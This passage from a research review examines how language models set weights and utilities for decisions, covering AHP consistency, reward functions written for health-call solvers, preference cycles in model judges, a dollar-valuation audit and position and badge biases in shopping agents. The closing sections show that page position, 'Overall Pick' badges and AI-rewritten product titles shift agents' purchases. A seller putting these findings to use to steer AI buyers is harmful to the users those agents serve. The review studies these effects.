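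People struggle with consistency too. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) asked groups of law students to apply the method to legal questions after guided training. The researchers had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

CritLens repairs a failing matrix with a program that tries different values on Saaty's scale until the ratio falls to 0.1 or below, while staying as close as it can to the original weights. All 117 matrices passed after this repair, with an average ratio of 0.007. But usually several repairs would work, and the arithmetic can't determine which answer was the mistake. In the example where the model answered 3 each time, changing the price–comfort answer to 4 makes the matrix pass, and price then counts 2.3 times as much as duration. Changing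 the price–duration answer to 2 also makes it pass, but price then counts only 1.6 times as much.

### Consistent and still wrong

The consistency ratio doesn't measure whether the weights match what the user wants. Reversing every answer in the worked example gives comfort a weight of 0.637 and price 0.105, and the ratio is still 0.033. A model that rates all the criteria as equally important gets a perfect ratio of 0, whatever the user wrote.

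*Doc2AHP*, for example, compares the rankings that different methods produced in a family-hotel scenario with the hotels' known quality levels, using a measure of the top five places on which 1 is perfect. When several copies of GPT-5.2 debated the weights, every matrix passed the test, but the ranking scored 0.912. A single copy failed the test on 11% of its matrices but scored 0.950. The debate itself may not have caused the worse ranking, because the methods also chose different criteria, but the perfect pass rate did not show that the ranking was worse.

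Consistency still has some value. When the researchers removed the consistency step from their method, its score in this scenario fell from 0.993 to 0.977. Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale. They had GPT-4.1 set weights for grading chatbot answers and tested on six benchmarks whether the resulting scores picked the better of two answers. On average across the benchmarks, equal weights picked the better answer 73.0% of the time. Weights the model named directly did so 73.2% of the time, and they did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks.

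Weights from pairwise comparisons reached 75.7% accuracy. In this method, the model picks which of two criteria matters more, without estimating by how much, and repeats inconsistent comparisons. Removing the repeats lowered accuracy on most of the benchmarks. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on a new task.

A sound procedure only helps if the model can carry it out. Han, Benamara and Zaraté compared ordinary prompting with instructions to carry out the whole analytic hierarchy process on legal questions with known answers. The instructions raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from 73% to 78%, but lowered that of Llama 3 8B from 68% to 53%. Splitting the process into separate steps lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 70%.

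Agreement among several models can be as misleading as consistency within one. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model play experts and propose weights. A program then drops the outliers and moves the remaining weights towards the average until they agree. The program produces this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the weights are right. The choice of which experts to simulate can also affect the weights. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), which used ChatGPT to weigh criteria for cybersecurity training facilities, acknowledges that simulating compliance auditors as well as technical experts would probably have shifted the weights.

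Good weights also can't make up for a missing criterion. In a CritLens case study, a procurement executive was choosing printers for remote workers. The model's initial criteria covered only 59% of the passages in customers' reviews. Many of the remaining passages were about clogged printheads, and when the executive added printhead reliability as a criterion, the second-place printer moved to first. In another case study, on hotels for a business trip, four of the model's criteria, including meeting facilities, didn't come up in any of the reviews.

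### Letting a solver maximise what the model writes

The model's choices matter more when a solver uses its numbers, because the solver will find whatever scores best under them, including solutions nobody intended. Several research groups have built such systems but checked quite different things.

Public health was an early application. Programmes can contact only a limited number of people at a time, and planners often treat the choice of whom to contact as a restless bandit problem, in which each person's situation keeps changing whether or not anyone contacts them. A reward function sets how much each outcome is worth for each person, and a solver uses it to choose whom to contact. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro write the reward function from a request in ordinary language, then revise it after seeing simulated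 results. In a simulation of a maternal health programme, this came close to the results of reward functions tuned by people. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) instead trains a model further to improve its translation of requests into reward functions.

A reward function written to help one group can hurt others. In *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024), the language model therefore only writes candidate reward functions. A separate program chooses among them using a social welfare function, a rule picked by the user that combines the effects on different groups into one number. In the paper's experiments, this gave more balanced results than letting the language model choose.

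A new reward function may also discard a goal that the programme spent years refining. VORTEX addresses this risk by keeping the original reward and having the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the experiments) write only a bonus for certain groups. The solver maximises the sum of the original reward and the bonus. The model then receives feedback on how the original reward and each group's share of the calls have changed, and adjusts the bonus.

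Xiong and Tambe tested VORTEX on 800 simulated mothers, half of them with low incomes, with up to 400 calls per round. Without a bonus, 22% of the calls went to low-income mothers. After a request to favour them, the share rose to 75%, and the original reward fell somewhat. Over five rounds, that reward stayed much steadier under VORTEX than under DLM, where it fell by a large fraction at one point.

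The rise to 75% counts as a success in the experiment, but the request was only to "slightly prefer" low-income mothers. Half the mothers had low incomes, so a 75% share gave them three times as many calls as the better-off half. A health worker making that request might have meant 55%. The simulation measured the original reward and the share of calls, but nobody asked health workers whether the result matched their request.

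Xiong and Tambe also prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal plan without anyone specifying a weight. But they assume that the model's bonus corresponds to some hidden weight between the original goal and the preference, and that the written feedback points the model in roughly the right direction. The model therefore still sets a weight, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the health worker would have chosen the same one.

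Kuroki and colleagues tested LAPPI with 12 users, who each planned three one-day trips, two with versions of the system and one with ordinary tools (Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT). All 24 of the system's plans met the time limit, while 4 of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools exceeded even the 10-hour maximum. Participants also had more confidence in the system's plans, but didn't rate them significantly higher for reflecting their preferences (*p* = 0.174). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

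The researchers also had GPT-4 plan the routes itself from the same scores. Its routes collected about 28 points on average, compared with 37 to 39 for the solver's. This shows that the solver plans routes better, but not that the scores were right, because GPT-4 had set them. To test the scores directly, the researchers could have asked the participants to score the sights and compared the two sets.

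The solver's formula also limits which requests LAPPI can meet. A traveller can ask for an early lunch, but the formula cannot require a stop at a particular time. Kuroki and colleagues suggest letting the model add constraints to the formula, which would make LAPPI more flexible but also give the model more ways to misstate the problem.

Of the three systems, only DeLLMa has had its choices compared with real outcomes. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses decisions whose results depend on unknown events, such as which fruit a farmer should plant. The language model lists the unknowns, such as the weather, and estimates how likely each possibility is. The program samples possible futures from these estimates, and the language model ranks combinations of a choice and a future, such as planting avocados in a drought. A statistical model fits a utility to the rankings, much as LILO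 does with its pairwise labels. The program then averages each choice's utility over the futures and picks the choice with the highest average.

The researchers checked the fruit choices against the following year's prices and yields in California. They checked a second set of choices, between stocks, against returns in December 2023. With GPT-4, the best version picked the right fruit in 73% of problems and the right stock in 64%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 33% on fruit and 35% on stocks when asked directly.

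These results rest on less evidence than they seem to. The 120 fruit problems are all the groups of two or more that can be made from the same seven fruits in a single year. That year's best fruit is the right answer in the 63 groups that contain it, so a method that happened to favour that fruit would get more than half the problems right. The stock problems also depend on just seven stocks in one month.

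The test also barely measures how well a model reads a person's preferences. The farmer wanted the most revenue and the investor the highest return, so the hard part was predicting the future. A separate check came closer to measuring this by comparing three models' rankings with human judgements on 412 pairs of choices and futures. The models matched the human judgements 65% to 68% of the time, and the human judges agreed with one another 67% of the time. But the judges were the researchers and five volunteers, who were interpreting an imaginary farmer's or investor's goal instead of stating their own.

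### Correcting the weights before they decide anything

Despite these problems, written weights have a large advantage over a model's direct choice because people can examine them before they are used. Some errors are obvious on reading, such as a positive weight on exam conflicts in a formula where higher scores win. Others appear when someone tests the weights on cases with a known answer. If the traveller has already turned down a 400-dollar flight for a slower one at 300 dollars, the formula should rank the slower flight higher.

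The program can also calculate how precise the weights need to be. Among flights P, Q and R, flight Q is the best choice whenever an hour is worth between about 33 and 100 dollars. The traveller doesn't have to choose between 50 and 60, because the booking would be the same. The program only needs to prompt the traveller when the model's estimate is close to 33 or 100.

Corrections take less work when the weights are kept separate from the evidence. In CritLens, each product has a score on each criterion based on customers' reviews, and changing a weight reorders the list without rescoring the products. The eight students who tried the system gave its weight adjustment 4.5 or more out of 5 on both questions about it. They gave 3.9 to a display that shows where the matrix behind the weights is inconsistent, and those who didn't know the analytic hierarchy process found it abstract. So people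 may be able to correct weights by dragging them and watching the list change, even if they understand little of the matrix.

A simulation can show the effect of weights that are hard to interpret. A health worker may have no opinion on whether a bonus of 0.3 is too large, but can see from a simulation that three-quarters of next week's calls would go to half of the mothers, and can ask for that half to get a smaller share before anyone misses a call.

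## Do the model's judgements fit any single objective?

A model's judgements fit a single objective only roughly. Strong models seldom contradict themselves when they choose between clearly different options, so one ranking describes most of those choices well. But when researchers asked six models to express a user's preferences in dollars, they found that for each model, no single utility function could reproduce all its answers. LILO, LISTEN and similar systems rely on such a function. Where none exists, the winning candidate can depend on which questions the program asked.

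### When a single utility function exists

Suppose a model has compared every pair of candidates on a list, with no ties. A utility function can reproduce its choices if and only if they contain no cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Without cycles, one candidate beats all the others and gets the highest number. The same is true of the remaining candidates, so the next number down goes to the one that beats the rest, and so on to the end of the list. With a cycle, no assignment of numbers works, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Any longer cycle includes three candidates that form a cycle themselves, so researchers only need to check candidates three at a time.

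A function built this way ranks the candidates but doesn't show how much better one is than another. If the model also gives the sizes of these differences, they fit a single function only if they sum to zero around every loop, meaning every path through the candidates that ends where it began. Suppose the model's answers are that C is worth 30 dollars more to the traveller than B, and E is worth 40 dollars more than C. E must then be worth 70 dollars more than B, because 30 + 40 − 70 = 0. If the third answer is 100 dollars instead, the order is still E, C, B, with no cycle, but no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

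Ford and colleagues show that a utility function exists if the differences around every loop sum to zero. It can assign B a value of zero and every other candidate the total of the differences along any path from B. All paths from B to a given candidate give the same total, so the values never conflict.

### How a cycle lets the order decide

In the earlier example, the model prefers flight B to C, C to E, and E to B. A program compares two of these flights, then compares the winner with the third.

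| Compared first | Winner | Next opponent | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B | E | E |
| C and E | C | B | B |
| E and B | E | C | C |

The flight that misses the first comparison always wins, although the model's preferences are the same in every row.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a cycle can also cost money. Suppose the model will pay five dollars to switch to a flight it prefers. A seller could move it from B to E, from E to C, and from C back to B, leaving the traveller with the original flight and 15 dollars less.

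### How often model judges produce cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in two older OpenAI models' judgements of chatbot answers. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8.5% of the instructions, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, however different the chatbots were. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

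Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

AlpacaEval, the benchmark in this experiment, ranks chatbots by how often each one beats a fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ranking with each of 20 chatbots as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position every time. Averaged over all the instructions, no three chatbots formed a cycle, but the win rates were inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so it should have beaten Claude 3 Opus as often as GPT-4o did, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. Small inconsistencies like this are enough to reorder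 chatbots of similar quality.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each chatbot *i* a strength *β*ᵢ, chosen so that the probability of *i* beating *j* comes as close as possible to the results:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ))

The new ranking agrees slightly better than AlpacaEval's with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. After an adjustment for answer length, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.964, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval's method, where 1 means an identical order. It also needs many more comparisons, because ranking 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings instead of 19. A faster version pairs each new chatbot with others that have similar ratings, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It can place one new chatbot on a list of 20 in about five pairings, with nearly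 the same accuracy.

A round-robin removes the effect of order but leaves the cycle in place. B, C and E would tie, with one win and one loss each. The result also depends on which other candidates take part. If the list gained a near-copy of C that also lost to B and beat E, B would have two wins and E would still have one. A round-robin is also impractical for lists as long as the 903 Chicago flights.

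Cycle rates differ widely among more recent judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found more cycles with weaker judges and with items of similar quality. The candidates an optimisation loop keeps tend to become more similar in quality as the search goes on, so cycles should be most common near the end, when the loop is choosing among its best candidates.

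Reducing cycles doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge on comparisons by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. In the small judge's comparisons, 64% of answers belonged to at least one cycle. This is much higher than the cycle rates above because one cycle can include many answers, and some cycles pass through ties. Removing contradictory comparisons from the training data lowered the share to 51%, but raised the judge's agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

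### Asking for one preference in two ways

Ford and colleagues tested amounts as well as order. They gave each model a preference statement, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and asked two kinds of question about what the user would pay. In item questions, they described a flight without its price and asked for the most the user would pay. In offer-pair questions, they described two flights with their prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to like both equally. A positive answer means the second flight could cost more, so the user prefers it at its current price.

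To connect the two kinds of answer, the researchers assume that

*U*(*x*, *p*) = *U*(*x*) − *p*

where *U*(*x*) is the dollar value of flight *x* and *p* is its price. In other words, paying a dollar more always makes an offer worse by one dollar, whichever flight it is.

Suppose the model's valuations are 400 dollars for flight *x* and 520 for flight *y*, and the flights cost 300 and 450. The traveller would gain 100 dollars from buying *x* and 70 from buying *y*, so *x* is better by 30 dollars. But when the program prompts the model to compare the two offers directly, its answer is that *y* would be as good as *x* if *y* cost 20 dollars more, which makes *y* better by 20. The two comparisons differ by 50 dollars, or 13% of the mean price of 375.

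This comparison between item and offer-pair answers is one of two local tests in the audit. The other uses only offer-pair questions and checks whether the direct comparison of *x* and *y* equals the sum of the comparisons of *x* with *m* and *m* with *y*, where *m* is an intermediate offer. If *m* is 60 dollars better than *x* and *y* is 10 dollars worse than *m*, then *y* should be 50 dollars better than *x*. A direct answer of 20 would leave a gap of 30 dollars.

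A global test considers all the answers about one preference statement together. It looks for the set of dollar values that comes closest to the model's average answers, and measures the error that remains:

*T* = √( mean of (average answer − answer implied by the values)² )

Each item can have any value, regardless of duration, airline or anything else, so the test doesn't penalise a model for unusual tastes. In the example, the item answers make *y* worth 120 dollars more than *x*, while the offer-pair answer makes it worth 170 more (the price difference of 150 plus 20). The closest fit values *x* at about 383 dollars and *y* at 537, missing each of the three answers by about 17 dollars. After subtracting the prices, *y* is better than *x* by only about three dollars, much less than the error.

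Even a consistent model would show some error, because its answers vary from call to call. The test used 2,000 simulated sets of answers with the same variation but no underlying disagreement. A model failed if its error was larger than this variation could plausibly explain.

### What the audit found

In July 2026, the researchers asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times per question. The questions fell into nine groups, covering flights, apartments and hotels with three preference statements for each. Five of the models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

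The errors in the table are percentages of the mean listed price. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which the item questions clearly favoured one offer and the offer-pair question clearly favoured the other.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 of 48 |
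| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 of 48 |

Depending on the model, answers about items and about pairs of offers disagreed by more than noise in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but the disagreement reversed the preferred offer in only 2.1% to 12.5%. A 50-dollar disagreement doesn't change which offer is preferred when one is better by 200 dollars, but it can when the offers are close, as flight offers often are. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the audit, reversed its preference in 5 of the 18 flight comparisons.

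The hotel errors are much larger. There were only three hotel rooms, described by star rating alone and priced at 100, 550 or 1,000 dollars a night, so the fit had only three values to adjust for 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers about flights. If the disagreements had been equally large for hotels and flights and had followed no pattern, this difference would have raised the hotel error by only about a third. A likelier cause is that a star rating gives little idea of a normal price, so the model may rely on the prices in the offer-pair question, which the item question doesn't show.

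The errors also seem to depend on the preference statement. For Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS, the errors on flights and apartments were largest when the statement put travel time or space ahead of price. Perhaps a preference for more space makes dollar values less clear than a preference for low rent does.

The audit's assumption about price could be at fault rather than the model, because a sensible person on a tight budget could also fail. A traveller with only 350 dollars can pay at most that much for either a good flight or an excellent one. The item answers for the two flights are then the same, although the traveller would pay 100 dollars more for the excellent flight if both were cheap. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes binding budgets. However, none of the nine statements gives a budget figure, so budgets probably don't explain most of the failures.

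### Why asking again doesn't remove the error

Ford and colleagues divide each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility + persistent discrepancy + noise

Noise varies from call to call and averages out. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 dollars, the average of 15 calls is uncertain by about 8 dollars and the average of 900 calls by 1 dollar. The persistent discrepancy is the same in every call, so it stays in the average. If the model's typical answers put *x* ahead by 30 dollars on the item questions and *y* ahead by 20 on the offer-pair question, averaging thousands of calls will only make both estimates more precise.

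Noise also affects which model fails. For the apartment statement that emphasised low rent, Qwen's error was 67 dollars and Claude's was 28, yet only Claude failed. Qwen's answers must have varied so much that noise alone could account for its larger error. Qwen's fewer failures are therefore not evidence that it is more coherent.

To find a persistent discrepancy, a developer has to ask the model a different question, such as one that splits the change between the same two offers into smaller steps. Ford and colleagues tried this with four gradual changes, such as an apartment's floor area increasing step by step. GPT-5.5's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 5.8% of the price with two steps and 11.6% with 16. For GPT-OSS, the gap grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. Four paths are too few to establish a general rule, but many optimisation loops compare a candidate with a slightly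 altered version of itself. A series of small improvements that the model approves may add up to something quite different from its direct comparison of the start and the end.

### What a fitted utility can repair

LILO treats contradictory labels as noise around a single utility function. It fits this function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar utilities and estimates its own uncertainty. In the main experiments, the language model could label 64 pairs in each round. If the language model mislabels one pair, labels on related pairs can outweigh the mistake.

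This works well for occasional errors. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten simulated problems, where it generally found good solutions sooner than a standard method that saw the exact utility of two results per round. The language model was Llama 3.3 70B, which later failed in all nine groups of Ford and colleagues' audit. Both findings can hold because LILO labels results using only one kind of question, so it can't run into disagreements between two kinds. Interpretation may also have been easier than it would be in practice, because Llama also played the user, answering from a description of the true utility, and a model may understand its own phrasing better than a person's.

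No fitted utility can represent a stable cycle of preferences. Suppose the model prefers flight B to C, C to E and E to B, each nine times out of ten. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three flights the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every comparison. The program would then treat it as indifferent among the flights, even though the model's three preferences are strong and conflict with one another.

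Choice probabilities can also rule out a single utility when there is no cycle. If a model picks B over C 70% of the time and C over E 80% of the time, one utility with the same independent noise on every candidate would place B at least as far ahead of E as C is. The model should then pick B over E at least 80% of the time, a rule known as strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picks B over E only 60% of the time breaks this rule, even though it still ranks B first, C second and E third. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, which no single ranking with independent noise could explain. LILO's formula makes the same assumption about noise, so fitting it can make a real change in the model's criteria look like randomness.

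### Are larger models more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' preferences fit a single objective more closely as the models grow. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Larger models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rate fell below 1% of triples in the largest. A fitted utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted function predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

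These results don't contradict the dollar audit, because they concern which option a model picks, not how much better it judges that option to be. Many of the 500 outcomes are also very different, which makes cycles less likely than among similar flights. And the researchers asked what the model itself preferred. A model could rank world events consistently and still be inconsistent about what a particular traveller would pay for an earlier departure.

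Zhou and Ackerman also found that a utility may not carry over from one task to another. They told models that good work on an essay or translation would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to try hard did improve the work in most cases.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the effect of model size. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and rewrote each in seven versions, from least to most desirable. Each model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Its chance of picking the rewritten outcome should never fall as the outcome improves, but on average this held for only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences. Claude Opus 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. Without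 reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.1%. Reasoning raised those scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's.

The test is strict, since a single small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. But the dips conflict with the models' direct comparisons, in which they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time. In an optimisation loop, such a dip could make an improved candidate lose to a rival that the original version beat, and the loop would discard the improvement.

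Economists have their own version of the no-cycle condition. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals that the shopper likes the first basket at least as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Sydney Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function exactly when these revealed preferences contain no contradictory cycles. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its consistency score averaged above 0.997 out of 1, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But when the closely related GPT-3.5-Turbo judged chatbot answers, it produced cycles almost as often as random choices would. A high consistency score on simple numerical choices is therefore weak evidence that a model will be consistent on other tasks, such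 as judging text.

Buchanan and Foster ran a broader test in which 12 models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments very consistently, scoring between 0.857 and 1 for avoiding cycles. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others changed how strongly the models preferred one original investment to the other. On a scale where 1 means that the extra option had no effect, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1 for avoiding cycles but only 0.503 on this test. Much as in the dollar audit, the ranking was stable but the strength of preference wasn't. That may be good enough for a loop that only uses the ranking of candidates, but it is a bigger problem for one that uses the strength of a preference to decide whether a better material is worth another week of tests.

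### Would a person do better?

People are inconsistent too. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that their choices can form cycles, and how people are asked what they would pay is known to affect their answers. But as Ford and colleagues note, later research found that these cycles occur mostly among options of nearly equal value. Once researchers account for ordinary noise in choices, serious violations are rare.

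The audit had no human comparison, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, or which of a model's conflicting answers is closer to the truth. If the item questions favour flight *x* and the offer-pair question favours flight *y*, the traveller might agree with either. Researchers could test this by asking people to write preference statements and then answer both kinds of question. If people's two sets of answers also differed by 50 dollars, the model might be reproducing a real ambiguity in what the flight is worth to them. If the two sets agreed, the program could use whichever kind of question brought the model closer to people's answers.

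## How much do wording, order and persona change the choice?

Wording, order and persona can change a model's choice when the candidates are close, and do so less often when one is clearly better. A formula fitted to thousands of GPT-4.1's choices predicts that, on a shop page with eight identical products, the model would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. Some models from 2026 are much less sensitive to order, but others still change their answer on nearly half of close comparisons when the two options swap places.

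A model's choice should stay the same when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning, reorders the candidates, adds a candidate that the user would never pick, or gives the model a persona that carries no information about the user, such as a first name. The choice should take into account relevant information about the user, such as "The user is a student on a tight budget", and a model that ignored it would be useless however stable its choices were.

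### Turning hotel choices into money

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) converts models' choices between hotel rooms into amounts of money, because a choice between two rooms doesn't show how strongly the model favoured one, or how far a reworded prompt moved it. The rooms come from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel and differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which runs from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers paired the 480 possible rooms at random, and three models chose one room from each of the 240 pairs for a user they had no information about.

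The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model. It gives each room a utility

*U* = *β*(view) × view + *β*(floor) × floor + … + *β*(price) × price

with a constant added for the room in second place, and assumes that the probability of choosing room A over room B is

P(A) = e^*U*(A) / (e^*U*(A) + e^*U*(B))

The fit finds the coefficients *β* that make the observed choices most likely. The willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed because a higher price lowers utility. If club access adds as much utility as a HK$850 price increase removes, the model's implied willingness to pay for club access is HK$850.

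The published coefficients apply to attributes divided by their standard deviations, so the calculation has to undo that scaling. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficients are 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 566:

(9.94 / 13.25) × (566 / 0.5) ≈ HK$849

The table averages each model's values over two runs, with the rooms in opposite orders. The last column comes from the 2015 study of people.

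| Attribute (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models valued the view much less than people did, and club access much more. Gemini, the newest, was closest to people on club access, the smartphone and refundable bookings, but not on the other three attributes. The human values are averages from one hotel more than ten years ago, not ground-truth utility for any particular user, and Reusens and colleagues use them only as a scale for interpreting the models' values.

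The constant in the formula, divided by the price coefficient, also gives the effect of order in Hong Kong dollars. For Gemini, being listed first helped a room about as much as a price cut of HK$100 to HK$150. For Llama, it was worth between HK$660 and HK$960, about what people would pay for the harbour view. GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. Several smaller models did so badly that the researchers left them out, including Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first room.

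### Saying the same thing differently

Three rewordings of the room descriptions had little effect on Gemini's values. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some turned negative, as if a worse view were better.

The length of a description mattered more. The prompt explained that the club serves breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and removing that explanation roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Adding two sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. These edits changed the information as well as the wording, and breakfast is worth something to most guests. Still, a hotel could gain an advantage by describing at length what its rivals mention briefly.

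In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two matching pairs of headphones and described the same fact differently for each. One had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the first pair until the model chose it only half the time. The increase needed was 22% for GPT-4o, 9% for Claude Haiku, 8% for Claude Sonnet and 2% for GPT-4o mini, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference. But writing a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o's choices.

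### Where the product sits on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested these effects on longer lists by showing three models mock shop pages, each with eight products in two rows of four. They asked for a good choice for a typical person. Across about 500 pages in each of eight product categories, they randomised the products' positions and badges and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a logit model much like the one for hotels.

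With eight identical products and no position bias, each position would win 12.5% of the time. The fitted coefficients imply these chances instead:

| Model | Best position | Chance | Worst position | Chance | Price rise that a move to the top row offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | Bottom row, first | 3% | 113% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | Bottom row, third | 4% | 91% |
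| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | Bottom row, second | 6% | 17% |

If a seller moved a product from the bottom row of the page to the top, they could roughly double its price without lowering the chance that Claude or GPT-4.1 picks it. The bias persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture, so it doesn't come from reading the image. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias.

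Badges had large effects too. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" badge lowered it to 8% or 9%. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so they carried no information about the products. A real shop may know something about the products it endorses, so following its badge isn't always a mistake.

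In another test, an AI rewrote the title of one product in each category without inventing features. That product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added almost 24 points.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on pairs of real products and had 30 people make the same kind of choices. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose a product when it viewed that product first, or when the product carried a sales message such as "This product is a best seller!" In the matched columns, both products had the same price and rating.

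| Chooser | Viewed first | Viewed first, matched | Sales message | Sales message, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −24 | +37 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −47 | +31 | +56 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −40 | +31 | +62 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −5 | +13 | +53 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +93 | +1 | 0 |
| People | +4 | not tested | +10 | not tested |

Most of the models favoured the second product, so a correction that suits one model could make another worse. People were less sensitive to both changes in this experiment, but in a song-choice task in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed less position bias than people did.

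### Does order only break ties?

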